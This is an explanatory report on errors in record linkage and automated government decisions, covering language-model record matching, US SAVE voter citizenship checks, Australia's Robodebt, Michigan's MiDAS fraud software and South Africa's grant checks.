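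Linkage can also miss many matches even when few of the links it makes are wrong. The health register listed 4,179 of the benefit applicants as dead, but the linkage to death records missed 315 of them. A benefits agency that relied on this linkage would have kept treating about one in 13 of the dead applicants as alive.

Hospitals have the same problem. *Accuracy of an XGBoost-based privacy preserving record linkage system* compared two systems for finding patients whom two Los Angeles hospital groups had both treated. An estimated 99% or more of the links were correct in almost every setting. But one system matched 9% of the 849,157 patients at its strictest threshold and 27% at a looser one, so the strict setting missed at least two thirds of the patients the hospitals shared. A doctor who took "no match" to mean "no earlier treatment" would often be wrong.

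### Language models that match records

Language models can recognise that two differently written names or addresses mean the same thing, which simple comparisons of spelling often miss. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) tested the models on pairs of records that analysts had already judged to match or not. The records described people and organisations, and came from public registers, including the sanctions lists that banks must check customers against. The existing software gave a match score of 0.98, close to the maximum, to two men on a Pakistani list who had the same name but different fathers and different identity numbers.

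GPT-4o classified 98.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 85.5% for the existing software. Part of the gap arose because the operators had set the existing software to catch nearly every possible match and leave analysts to remove the false ones. The models instead missed matches between names in different alphabets, and sometimes treated a one-day difference in a date as proof that two people were different.

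About 77% of the test pairs were true matches, a far higher share than a bank would see when screening customers. GPT-4o wrongly joined about 3.9% of the pairs that belonged to different people. If it kept the same error rates on 100,000 pairs of which only 100 matched, it would find about 99 of the matches and wrongly join nearly 3,900 other pairs, so only about 2.5% of the pairs it joined would be true matches. The real figure should be higher because the test left out the easiest non-matches, but an agency would have to measure it on its own records.

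A model may also make more false matches as it links more records. In *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models one or more verified records of a French company and asked whether a new record belonged to it. Six open models wrongly accepted records from different companies with similar names more often when given 16 verified records instead of one. The increase ranged from 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points across those six models and was 24 points for Claude Sonnet 5.

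The models also accepted more of the true matches, but they had mostly become more likely to accept any proposed match, and only slightly better at telling true from false. Errors then led to further errors. When the researchers put one wrong record among three correct ones, one model accepted 65% of the wrong company's other records, up from 33%.

A single record already identified Czech and Bulgarian companies by their full name and address. For these companies, additional correct records did not make the models more likely to accept a wrong one, but one wrong record among the correct ones still made the open models accept more of the wrong company's other records. On the French data, Han and colleagues found that five models identified 1.3 to 2.1 times as many true matches, with no detectable loss of precision, when the researchers used examples with known answers to set the acceptance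 threshold. The experiments concerned companies, so the size of the effect may differ for people.

A proposal at the ISI World Statistics Congress in 2025 gives the language model a smaller role. The established method scores every pair of records, and the model assesses only the ambiguous ones. Its answer raises or lowers the estimated probability of a match, so that fewer pairs need clerical review.

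### What reviewers can and cannot see

Researchers usually measure linkage software against human reviewers, but reviewers disagree. In *Enhancing Patient Identification Accuracy in Shared Child Health Records*, three people reviewed the same 5,740 flagged records from Laos. They found 3,409, 3,311 and 3,240 matches, and all three agreed on 3,191. At least one of the other two reviewers did not count about 6% of the first reviewer's matches. Even when all three agreed, they could be wrong, because they saw the same incomplete records.

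According to *Quality assessment in data linkage*, by Doidge, Christen and Harron, people can do better than the software only if they have enough information, which usually means more than the software had. The reviewers in Rio, for example, also saw addresses, which the software had not used in its scores. Sele and Chugunova's students had no information that the model lacked, and their changes made its predictions slightly worse. A clerk who sees only the two rows the software compared is in much the same position.

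Doidge and colleagues add that reviewers normally see only pairs the software has linked or nearly linked. Reviewers can therefore find false matches, but hardly any of the matches the software missed. Researchers can estimate how many it misses by checking people whose outcome they already know. In one study, 36 of 311 prisoners known to have died in prison did not link to a death record.

Clerical review is also expensive. In *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review*, Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues (2026) compared plans for reviewing about 23% and about 7% of the roughly 478,000 candidate pairs produced from a file of 50,000 records. The smaller sample roughly doubled the error in the estimated share of true matches, and the estimates worsened most for pairs with middling scores. They suggest concentrating on records with several plausible candidates, because a record with one clear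 candidate needs little human attention.

### Conditions for a reliable result

*EAP190 Quality of admin data linkage* (UK Statistics Authority, 2023) warns that the quality of linked administrative data has limits that may never be fully resolved. Records linked well enough for research may still be too poorly linked for decisions about individuals. If 1% of a million links are false, a statistician may be able to correct an average for the errors, but an agency that acts on each link will judge 10,000 people partly on somebody else's records.

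The most useful safeguard is a reliable identifier that all the files share. Schnell and Weiand simulated the German census with an artificial population of 80 million. In otherwise similar scenarios, giving 90% of a register's records a correct shared number reduced missed links by about 77%. The reduction was smaller than 90% because they assumed the records without a number would be the ones with the most errors. The number also has to belong to the right person. German authorities add it to old files by matching names and birth dates with the tax register, so mistakes in that step would carry over. In a pilot with the national weapons register, they could assign a number to only about 90% of people.

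The records must also be current. In the simulation, a register that nobody ever updated produced about 60% more missed links than one fully up to date. Even when a link is correct, an old record can cause trouble because a decision about the present may rely on facts about the past. Estonia, which uses registers in a similar way, has frequent evidence of where people are, such as digital prescriptions and medical bills. By contrast, Germany's driving-licence register holds no addresses and mostly records rare events.

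An agency needs to check that two values have the same definition and cover the same period before it compares them. If the tax office counts income by the year and the benefit office by the fortnight, matching names more accurately won't help. The agency would have to get fortnightly figures or ask the person for them.

It also needs to know its error rate for each group of people. Suppose a population of a million includes a minority of 10,000, and 5% of links are wrong for the minority but only 1% for everyone else. The overall error rate is 1.04%, which looks fine. Real error rates do vary between groups. Doidge and colleagues describe a study of English hospital records that looked at people who seemed to be in two distant hospitals at once and found that false links were related to premature birth and ethnic group. Lam and colleagues recommend reviewing extra pairs from minority groups,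 since a random sample may include too few to reveal a difference.

Uncertain pairs should go to someone who can get more evidence by looking at the original form, checking earlier addresses or contacting the person. This requires a budget. One of Schnell and Weiand's more favourable scenarios left about 450,000 missed links in a single register. At 15 minutes each, resolving them would keep about 66 people busy for a year and cost around €3.6 million. An agency that can't afford this could leave the pairs unlinked, as long as nobody treats the missing link as evidence against the person.

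Finally, someone must be able to correct the source. If a caseworker discovers that two people share a file and fixes only the case in hand, the next matching run may join the records again. Doidge and colleagues urge analysts to report errors to the people who do the linking, and urge those people to set up a system for receiving the reports. Errors need to be corrected quickly if the software builds on its earlier links, because in Han's experiments a single wrong record made it easier for more of the wrong company's records to be added. Removing the first wrong record would not remove those that followed, so the agency also has to keep a history of which links it made and why.

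## One data match used as a screen and as a verdict: citizenship checks on US voters

Since 2025, US states have checked tens of millions of registered voters against federal records to find people who aren't citizens. They use Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), an online service run by US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Given the same kind of result, some states looked for more evidence before acting, while Missouri told clerks to stop people from voting without waiting for more evidence.

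The government created SAVE in 1987 so that agencies could check whether immigrants qualified for benefits. Election officials rarely used it, according to *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* (Friedman and Orey, 2026), because they had to pay for each search, look up one person at a time and enter a DHS-issued immigration number, which they seldom had. In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give states free access to citizenship data. USCIS dropped the fees, allowed bulk uploads, added data from the Social Security Administration and the State Department, and let officials search by Social Security number. Within about a year, states had run about 60 million voters' names through SAVE, according to The Washington Times (2026).

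### How the match works

SAVE has no citizenship records of its own. It searches other federal databases, and the American Immigration Council's *Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE)* (2026) warns that these may be inaccurate or out of date. According to emails obtained by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune for a February 2026 investigation, SAVE first checks the citizenship information in Social Security records, and DHS searches other databases if that doesn't list the voter as a citizen.

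The method works least well for naturalised citizens (immigrants who have become citizens). Many got a Social Security number years before they naturalised, and nobody updated the record afterwards. Suppose a woman got her number in 2012 as a permanent resident and became a citizen in 2020. Social Security still lists her as a noncitizen. DHS has more accurate information about her, but searching it requires her immigration number, which isn't on the voter roll. If DHS can't find the number, SAVE may flag her as a potential noncitizen. Her passport would prove her citizenship, but DHS added passport data only after the first bulk checks.

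As with the out-of-date addresses in German registers, the software has linked the right person's records but relied on an old value in one of them. USCIS told Congress about other common errors, including those affecting people who were born abroad as citizens but never obtained an official record of it, and children with green cards who became citizens automatically through a parent (The Washington Times, 2026).

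USCIS also reported an accuracy rate of 98%, down from 99%, for the manual checks its staff make after SAVE flags someone who claims to be a citizen. A county can't tell from that rate how many people on a list from a bulk search are noncitizens.

### Why an accurate tool can produce unreliable flags

In December 2026, the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, published the first systematic evaluation of SAVE's use on voter rolls. SAVE flagged 0.018% of the voters it checked, and 22% of the people flagged were citizens, according to *1 in 5 'potential noncitizens' flagged by DHS database are citizens* (Stella, 2026). *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026) reports that the 22% figure comes from only four jurisdictions, the ones for which researchers had detailed data.

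If both rates held for a roll of 10 million voters, SAVE would flag 1,800 people, of whom about 400 would be citizens. The figure of 400 is rough because the two rates come from different samples. It is probably too low, since the center thinks more than 22% of the people flagged are citizens.

About 400 wrong flags among 10 million voters is a very low rate, one for every 25,000 voters. The flags are still unreliable because noncitizens on the rolls are so rare, which lowers the share of flags that are correct (the positive predictive value). The table compares this roll with an imaginary one on which 1% of voters are noncitizens and SAVE flags them all.

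| Of 10 million voters | Actual rates | 1% noncitizens |
|---|---|---|
| Noncitizens flagged | 1,400 | 100,000 |
| Citizens flagged | 400 | 400 |
| Share of flags that are right | 78% | 99.6% |

The flags could also become less reliable as the rolls improve. Suppose a state removes the 1,400 noncitizens and runs the same search a year later with the same data. SAVE would flag the same 400 citizens, plus the few noncitizens who had registered since, so nearly every flag would be wrong. To avoid this, the state would have to record who had already proved their citizenship.

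Naturalised citizens receive most of the wrong flags. If they make up a tenth of the roll and receive all 400, one in 2,500 of them is wrongly flagged, while no voter born in the US is.

### How Texas handled its flags

Texas had already had trouble with a similar list. In January 2019, state officials announced that they had used driver's licence data to find about 95,000 registered voters who appeared to be noncitizens. Someone who had shown a green card to get a licence and later become a citizen could end up on the list. The Texas Tribune later reported that many of the people listed were naturalised citizens, and that the state settled a lawsuit by agreeing to new procedures.

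In October 2025 Texas announced that it had run its full roll of more than 18 million voters through SAVE and found 2,724 potential noncitizens. The Secretary of State's *Texas Completes Citizenship Verifications in the SAVE Database* (2025) told counties to investigate them. Those voters would get a notice asking for proof of citizenship, and the county would cancel their registration if they didn't reply within 30 days. Anyone removed could get back on the roll immediately by showing proof at an elections office or polling place.

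The state already had some of that proof. Its Department of Public Safety, which issues driver's licences, asks applicants to show that they are citizens or are in the country lawfully, and keeps copies of their documents. The secretary of state's office neither checked the list against these records nor told counties to do so. Some counties checked anyway. Potter County found proof of citizenship for three of its nine flagged voters, and Travis County for 11 of its 97. Others sent the notices without checking, and some waited for more guidance.

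The secretary of state's office did not ask the department to check all 2,724 names until May 2026. The Texas Tribune later reported that after the department finished in June, the state told counties to reinstate citizens they had removed. The state elections director said most of the SAVE data agreed with the department's records.

The measured error rate for the same list rose as officials checked more people. In February 2026, among counties that had checked licence records or sent notices, just over 5% of flagged voters had proved to be citizens. By September, the state had confirmed that 578 of the 2,724 people on the list, or 21%, were citizens, according to a state press release quoted in Raw Story's *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters* (2026). For 506 of them, the proof came from passport data that DHS had added to SAVE after the first search.

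Texas also referred 117 people to its attorney general for possible illegal voting. About 2,000 other flagged people had neither proved their citizenship nor been referred. Some are probably noncitizens who never voted, and others may be citizens who missed the letter, so the number of referrals doesn't show how many flags were right.

Election staff in Denton County got clear answers for 26 of 84 flagged voters. Twelve were citizens, and the other 14 were noncitizens who had said so on their forms but were registered by election workers by mistake. The share of citizens among all 84 could therefore be anywhere from 14% to 83%. The county's elections administrator removed everyone who didn't send proof in time, but told reporters he feared that some were eligible.

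### How Missouri and Utah handled theirs

Missouri checked the citizenship of only about 6,000 voters whom officials had some reason to doubt. In November 2025 it sent lists of flagged voters to the counties. The secretary of state's office said it would work to verify the results, but told clerks to block the flagged voters from voting in the meantime.

The clerks soon recognised people among the flagged voters whom they knew to be citizens. Brianna Lennon, the clerk of Boone County, found a man whose registration form was initialled by one of her staff, who had helped him register at his naturalisation ceremony. The St. Louis city election board did not change its flagged voters' status, on its lawyer's advice. About 70 clerks from both parties complained to the speaker of the state House.

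In January the state sent out shorter lists and told clerks to restore the voters who were no longer on them. Boone County's list fell from 74 names to 33, and St. Louis County's from 691 to 133. When reporters asked Secretary of State Denny Hoskins whether it was a problem to bar people before verifying the results, he said that was a "good point".

The clerks caught these errors because they had registration forms and personal knowledge that the match lacked. But they received the names along with an instruction to suspend those voters, so even a quick investigation could come after a voter had lost the right to vote.

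Utah looked for more evidence at each stage. According to *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters* (2026), by FactCheck.org, officials began with licence records, which left the citizenship of 71,314 voters unclear. A SAVE check cut that number to 8,836, and staff then reviewed the remaining records and cut it to 486. The state wrote to those 486 and got 52 replies. In January 2026 it announced that it had confirmed one noncitizen on the roll, who had never voted.

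The low response rate in Utah gives reason to doubt the Texas procedure. If Utah had cancelled the registration of everyone who didn't reply, it would have removed 434 people. But Friedman and Orey report that a second audit in April, which covered more than 2 million records, found only 27 noncitizens and 25 likely ones. Most of the people who didn't reply were therefore probably citizens, so failing to answer an official letter is weak evidence that someone is a noncitizen.

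### The rule on checking a match before acting

Congress limited how agencies could use computer matches in 1988, long before states began checking voters in bulk. Under the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act, an agency that uses a match to judge someone's eligibility for a federal benefit can't cut off the benefit or take other adverse action on the result alone. It must first verify the information independently, tell the person what it found, and give them time to contest it, usually 30 days. The agency's data integrity board can waive the verification for some benefit records if it is highly confident that they are accurate.

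The Act therefore treats verification and notice as separate duties, so the agency has to look for evidence even if the person never replies to its letter. If the same standard applied to voters, Missouri's suspensions would fail it because they came before the state had verified the results. A Texas county would also fail it if it sent a letter without investigating and then treated silence as proof. Utah's staged review comes much closer to meeting the standard.

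But the Act doesn't clearly apply to voters. It defines a matching programme mainly in terms of federal benefits and federal personnel records, and doesn't mention voter rolls. SAVE's older agreements with election offices had a similar safeguard. If the first result identified someone as a noncitizen or couldn't confirm their citizenship, the office had to request a manual search of further databases, according to the Brennan Center, a voting-rights research group that has criticised SAVE.

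In June 2026 a federal judge blocked the expanded version of SAVE, ruling that it violated the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the Administrative Procedure Act. The Supreme Court lifted that block on 25 September. Declare's *Texas, Arizona Officials Release New Findings about Noncitizen Voters* (2026) explains that states could again check individual voters, but that federal law still barred them from uploading whole voter rolls so close to the November election. The Supreme Court's order gives states access to the tool, but it is not evidence of how accurate the tool's flags are. The June ruling did not protect people whom SAVE had already flagged, because states could continue investigating them.

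### Whether the tool is worth using

Supporters of SAVE can point out that most states don't ask for proof of citizenship when someone registers. Without a tool like this, a state checking a roll of 10 million voters might have to ask all of them for documents. SAVE reduces that number to about 1,800. In Utah, it settled the status of more than 62,000 people without anyone writing to them. It also did much better than Texas's own attempt in 2019, which flagged about 35 times as many people.

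The tool has also improved, so future searches won't necessarily be as bad as the first. If Texas's first search had included passport data, SAVE would presumably have cleared those 506 citizens. That would have left 2,218 flagged voters, of whom the state has since confirmed 72, or about 3%, as citizens. The true share of citizens could be much higher, because many people never replied.

Some of the people SAVE flags are ineligible, such as the 14 in Denton County. In Maricopa County, Arizona, SAVE flagged 137 people, and prosecutors investigated the 60 who had voted. Eight were noncitizens and 52 (87%) were citizens. The error rate among all 137 was probably lower, because noncitizens are less likely to vote. But even if the other 77 were all noncitizens, 38% of the county's flags would have been wrong.

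Critics object to more than the error rate, since a flag can have consequences for a citizen even if the county handles it carefully. Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division that oversees SAVE, says states must decide what to do when it can't confirm someone's citizenship, but he has also said that people flagged as noncitizens are referred to DHS for possible criminal investigation. *Texas election chief questioned federal citizen roll tool* (Contreras, 2026) reports that Jane Nelson, who as Texas secretary of state had called access to SAVE a "game changer", wrote to federal officials in April 2026 to question the accuracy of its data.

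The center concluded that SAVE performs poorly as the "sole arbiter" of citizenship but is valuable as an initial screen. A rough calculation supports this. Of the flagged voters in Texas who hadn't proved their citizenship, the state referred about 5% for possible illegal voting. If 5% of the 1,400 noncitizens and half of the 400 citizens in the earlier example would vote, cancelling every flagged registration would stop about 70 unlawful voters and 200 lawful ones. If people could show proof of citizenship at the polls, some of those 200 could still vote, but only those who brought the right papers.

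Checking the flags first would avoid most of that harm. At an hour each, checking 1,800 flags from a roll of 10 million voters would take one person about a year. Some people told Texas lawmakers to consider the burden that checking places on underfunded counties (The Texas Tribune, 2026), but the work is much quicker when the state searches its own licence records before sending out the list. Travis County officials want Texas to make that search standard practice.

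## Debts and fraud charges raised without a human check

The states that used SAVE could decide what to do about each flagged voter, but in Australia and Michigan, software turned a mismatch between records into a debt or a fraud finding, often without anyone reviewing the case. Hundreds of thousands of people got demands for money, and many owed nothing. Both governments had cut back the staff checks that used to follow such a mismatch. Those cuts may have caused the errors, or they may only have let errors with another cause reach far more people.

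### How Australia automated its income checks

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on their actual earnings for that fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, had long compared these reports with the annual figures that employers give the tax office. According to the overview of a later Royal Commission, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), staff used to follow up about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't explain the difference, required the employer to give more precise pay details. The department could raise a debt only after these checks.

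The scheme later known as Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and moved online in 2016. It started with 866,857 possible overpayments from three past tax years. At the old rate, staff would have needed about 43 years to review them. The government expected the package that included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and most of the savings depended on handling these cases without staff.

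Software now compared the two sets of figures, and the department sent the person a letter asking them to explain any difference online. The designers deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letter. If the person didn't reply or couldn't explain the difference, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year. It calculated a debt from these averages, and the department could add a 10% penalty. Compliance officers had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances, and often after the person had agreed that the average matched their real income.

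### Income that nobody earned

Suppose someone earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and goes on benefits. They truthfully report no income for the rest of the year. The tax office has only the annual total, and dividing it by 26 gives A$500 a fortnight.

| | Real income per fortnight | Averaged income per fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$1,000 | A$500 |
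| 13 fortnights on benefits | A$0 | A$500 |
| Total for the year | A$13,000 | A$13,000 |

The total is right, but the software has added A$500 of income that the person didn't earn to every fortnight on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the person seems to have been overpaid by A$200 each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$2,600, or A$2,860 with the penalty, for someone who owes nothing. The software also understates their income in the first half of the year, but this doesn't reduce the debt because they claimed no benefit then.

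Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't.

In principle, people could correct the error by replying to the letter, but the letter could ask about earnings from five years earlier, and the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business. Letters also went to old addresses and to online accounts that people no longer checked. According to the overview in Tasmanian Times, only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots made contact. Some who did log on confirmed that the annual figure was right without being warned that the software would average it. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to the online system.

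### Counting the people and the money

In 2020 the government announced that it would refund every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It paid back A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off another A$1.751 billion in unpaid debts.

Politicians have given higher counts. The New Daily (2023) quotes a minister citing 433,000 victims, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000. The 381,000 figure covers only people who got money back. The higher counts probably include people whose debts the government cancelled before they had paid anything, and perhaps others who had to answer a letter but never received a debt. Some people who got refunds had probably been overpaid, even though averaging couldn't prove it, so none of these figures is a count of people who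 owed nothing.

There were even more reviews. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) gives figures for three phases of the scheme that add up to about 1.15 million reviews, though one person could have several for different years.

People with debts from averaging also brought a class action against the government. Its chief legal adviser on such matters, the Solicitor-General, warned in May 2020 that it was bound to lose the claim of unjust enrichment. The government settled that November, on the day the trial was due to start.

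### What officials knew

Officials had warnings of the illegality before the plan went to Cabinet. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might be unlawful. A paper for ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. The version that went to Cabinet the next month didn't mention averaging and said no legislation was needed.

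Eleven years later, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The Commission classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct and cleared the four other people it investigated. It did not refer either official for prosecution, because a criminal court couldn't hear some of their key admissions.

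The Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme in early 2017, when newspapers were full of reports of false debts. Instead, Social Services obtained new internal legal advice that allowed averaging "as a last resort" but cited no legislation or cases. The Ombudsman then reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers used that report to answer critics. About 81% of the reviews were in phases that began in 2017 or later.

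Tribunal rulings didn't stop the scheme either. Several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Human Services recalculated the debts in those cases but neither appealed nor changed its method for anyone else, according to the overview in Tasmanian Times. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so other people with the same kind of debt had little chance of learning about these rulings. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent the department draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but the department never had it finalised. The government didn't stop relying on averages alone until November 2019, after two people had taken their cases to the Federal Court.

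These events weaken the case for replacing case-by-case checks with institutional oversight. Australia had an Ombudsman, a tribunal, an information commissioner and an office that coordinated government legal work, and the Royal Commission found all of them ineffective at stopping the scheme. The Ombudsman relied on the departments for evidence, and they misled him. Staff had previously looked for evidence before raising a debt, but officials chose to make people disprove it instead. A clerk with the power to correct individual debts could have helped some people, but couldn't have made the method lawful.

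### What the Royal Commission recommended

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. It said agencies that use them should give people a clear way to seek review, explain the process in plain language on their websites, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. In a second recommendation, it proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. Neither recommendation requires a person to check every decision.

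Other recommendations deal with the failures that let the scheme continue. They include attaching legal advice to Cabinet proposals, publishing important first-level tribunal decisions on social security, and giving officials a legal duty to help the Ombudsman.

In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 recommendations, some of them only in principle. It committed to developing a legal framework for automated decisions, but on legislation it promised only to "consider opportunities". By March 2026 the government had implemented the recommendations on the budget process and on dealing with the Ombudsman, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. These changes should make it harder to hide legal advice, but they don't set rules for the software.

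### Michigan's fraud software

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced a 30-year-old computer system with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) reports that one aim was to save money by cutting more than 400 jobs, about a third of the agency's staff. In 2014 the agency recorded over 26,000 fraud cases, more than five times the yearly average, according to Michigan Public (2015).

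MiDAS made much the same averaging error as Robodebt. Federal judge Lawson explains in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020) that if an employer didn't itemise someone's weekly pay, the software spread their quarterly earnings evenly over 13 weeks. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes a man who earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before losing his job in February. The agency divided this by 13 and claimed he had earned $723.62 every week until the end of March, including the weeks when he was unemployed.

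The software was also missing records. GovTech's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes evidence that some data was lost in the move from the old system. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, had correctly told the agency in 2013 that he had quit his job, but MiDAS accused him of fraud. A judge dismissed the accusation in April 2014 and blamed a "glitch" in the new system. Faxed forms could also be missed, because the agency scanned them into a separate archive that MiDAS couldn't read.

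Fraud requires intent, and the software used a questionnaire to try to establish it. The questionnaire asked people whether they had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. Anyone who chose "I needed the money" as the reason was guilty of fraud under the system's if-then rules, even if they had denied giving false information. The same applied to anyone who didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post.

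Many people never saw the questionnaire. The software could look back six years, so it often posted the form to the online accounts of people who had stopped claiming long ago. An email told them to check the account but didn't mention fraud. Paper forms went to the last known address, even after earlier letters had come back undelivered. Lawson writes in a companion opinion that the old form had warned that not replying would lead to a fraud finding, but the new one did not.

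The software then issued the penalty automatically. For overpayments of $500 or more, the penalty was four times the overpayment, plus interest of 1% a month. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, got a penalty of $28,380 on top of a demand for $7,095. If someone didn't appeal within 30 days or pay, the agency could take their tax refund and part of their wages.

### What the error rates show

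The agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases alone in August 2015. It then reviewed 22,427 of those findings and concluded that 20,965 were wrong, the 93% error rate reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The final review covered every fraud penalty from the period that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives these results:

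| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By software | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software flagged the case and an investigator handled it | 22,589 | 44% |

Human review may have reduced wrongful penalties by much more than the halved error rate suggests, or not at all. The table includes only people whom the agency penalised, so it leaves out anyone an investigator cleared. Suppose the software flags 1,000 people and 150 of them committed fraud. If the agency penalises all 1,000 without review, it is wrong about 850 of them, or 85%. If investigators review the cases and penalise all 150 fraudsters and 118 other people, the error rate is 44%. The error rate falls by about half, but the number of wrongful penalties falls by 86%.

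Alternatively, the investigators may have received stronger cases, which could explain their lower error rate even if they cleared no one. The agency didn't assign cases to them at random, so the figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

The agency's review method also affects the comparison. According to Lawson, reviewers overturned every finding that rested on a failure to reply. If software made most of those findings, this policy alone would raise the software's reversal rate. The two groups are also hard to separate. The agency counted nearly two thirds of the findings in the table as the software's, but elsewhere estimated that only about 14.8% of fraud findings potentially came from full automation. A staff member might only have recorded that a questionnaire hadn't come back. When staff did decide a case, they could use the same if-then rules as the software.

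In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The 85% is therefore an error rate for fraud findings, not for overpayments.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives an interim count of fraud findings with staff involvement, which shows more clearly what went wrong. The agency had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 such findings. In 72% of the reversals (about 4,950, or a third of all the findings in the count), the original finding relied on wages averaged over a quarter. In another 15%, reviewers contacted the claimant and learned something new. Better investigation the first time might have prevented many of those errors, but a clerk who accepted the averaged wages would have repeated the software's mistake.

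### Who chose Michigan's rules

The consultants who advised Michigan recommended averaging when neither the employer nor the claimant gave good information. They also wanted to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought the penalties too harsh. But Lawson notes that they suggested having the software propose a decision for an examiner to review, rather than full automation. An examiner who disagreed would need a manager's approval. The agency controlled the rules and went further than the consultants advised.

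Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. The word "solely" weakens the ban, as it does Article 22 of the GDPR, because an agency can comply by having a person apply a bad rule. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes a stricter procedure, in which trained staff investigate every fraud case and contact the claimant or employer if they need more information. But an advocate told Metro Times that many of the abusive standards continued after people took over from the software. That is one critic's opinion, but judges also reversed or changed 41% of the agency decisions they heard on appeal in the year to September 2016, which began after the software had stopped deciding fraud cases alone. Appeals tend to involve the more doubtful decisions, so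 the rate for all decisions was probably lower.

The state refunded about $20.8 million, and WKAR (2017) reports that the state also dropped criminal charges against 186 people. Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people in January 2024. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, Sutton (2023) ruled for two agency supervisors sued as individuals, because the remaining plaintiffs hadn't shown that the procedures in their cases violated clearly established law.

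### South Africa's bank-account test

South Africa had a similar problem with refusals of benefits. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about US$23) a month to people with no income. From 2022, people could apply only online, and software checked their bank accounts and government records. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money held for someone else. Applicants also had to appeal online.

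The number of recipients fell from 16 million to 5.6 million. This doesn't show how many refusals were wrong, since some of the people refused may have had other income. In January 2025 the High Court held that several of the grant's regulations were unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in August 2026.

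A person applying the same test would also have mistaken a loan for income. Someone who could ask about the deposit might have corrected the mistake, but only if the rules allowed them to accept the answer.

### How automation made the failures worse

The missing human check didn't cause the averaging error. In 2015, Human Services ran a manual version of Robodebt in which staff still raised debts from tax data when people didn't reply. In Michigan, averaged wages led to thousands of bad findings in cases with staff involvement. Removing the older check did matter, because Australian compliance officers used to ask employers for details that would have exposed the error. Having a person approve the average would not restore that protection unless someone also made those inquiries.

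The cost of an investigation had also limited how many weak cases the department pursued. Suppose a review costs A$200 and recovers A$2,000 if the debt is real. The department loses money if fewer than one case in ten is a real debt, so it has a reason to choose cases carefully. If automation cuts the cost to A$2, one real debt in a thousand cases is enough to cover it. The incentive to pursue weak cases is even stronger if people who owe nothing also pay, because the department then makes money from its mistakes. In Michigan, Charette reports, the new fraud cases and penalties raised the agency's income from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year.

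Speed made errors harder to contain. In September 2016 Robodebt went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. Staff had previously reviewed that many files in a year. A fault that took three months to discover would have affected about 5,000 files under the old system and 260,000 letters under the new one. Courts and tribunals work far more slowly than these systems, and each ruling usually settles one person's case. In April 2014 a Michigan judge blamed MiDAS for a false accusation, but the agency let it keep deciding cases for another 16 months.

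Much of the saving came from moving work to the public. If each of Robodebt's first 866,857 reviews had taken the person under review three hours, the public would have done 2.6 million hours of unpaid work, roughly what 1,500 full-time staff do in a year. People who wanted help often couldn't get it. Undark reports that Michigan's agency left about 90% of more than 260,000 calls unanswered in one month of 2014. Some of the work came back to the government anyway, because the Australian department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries. It never achieved the savings it had predicted.

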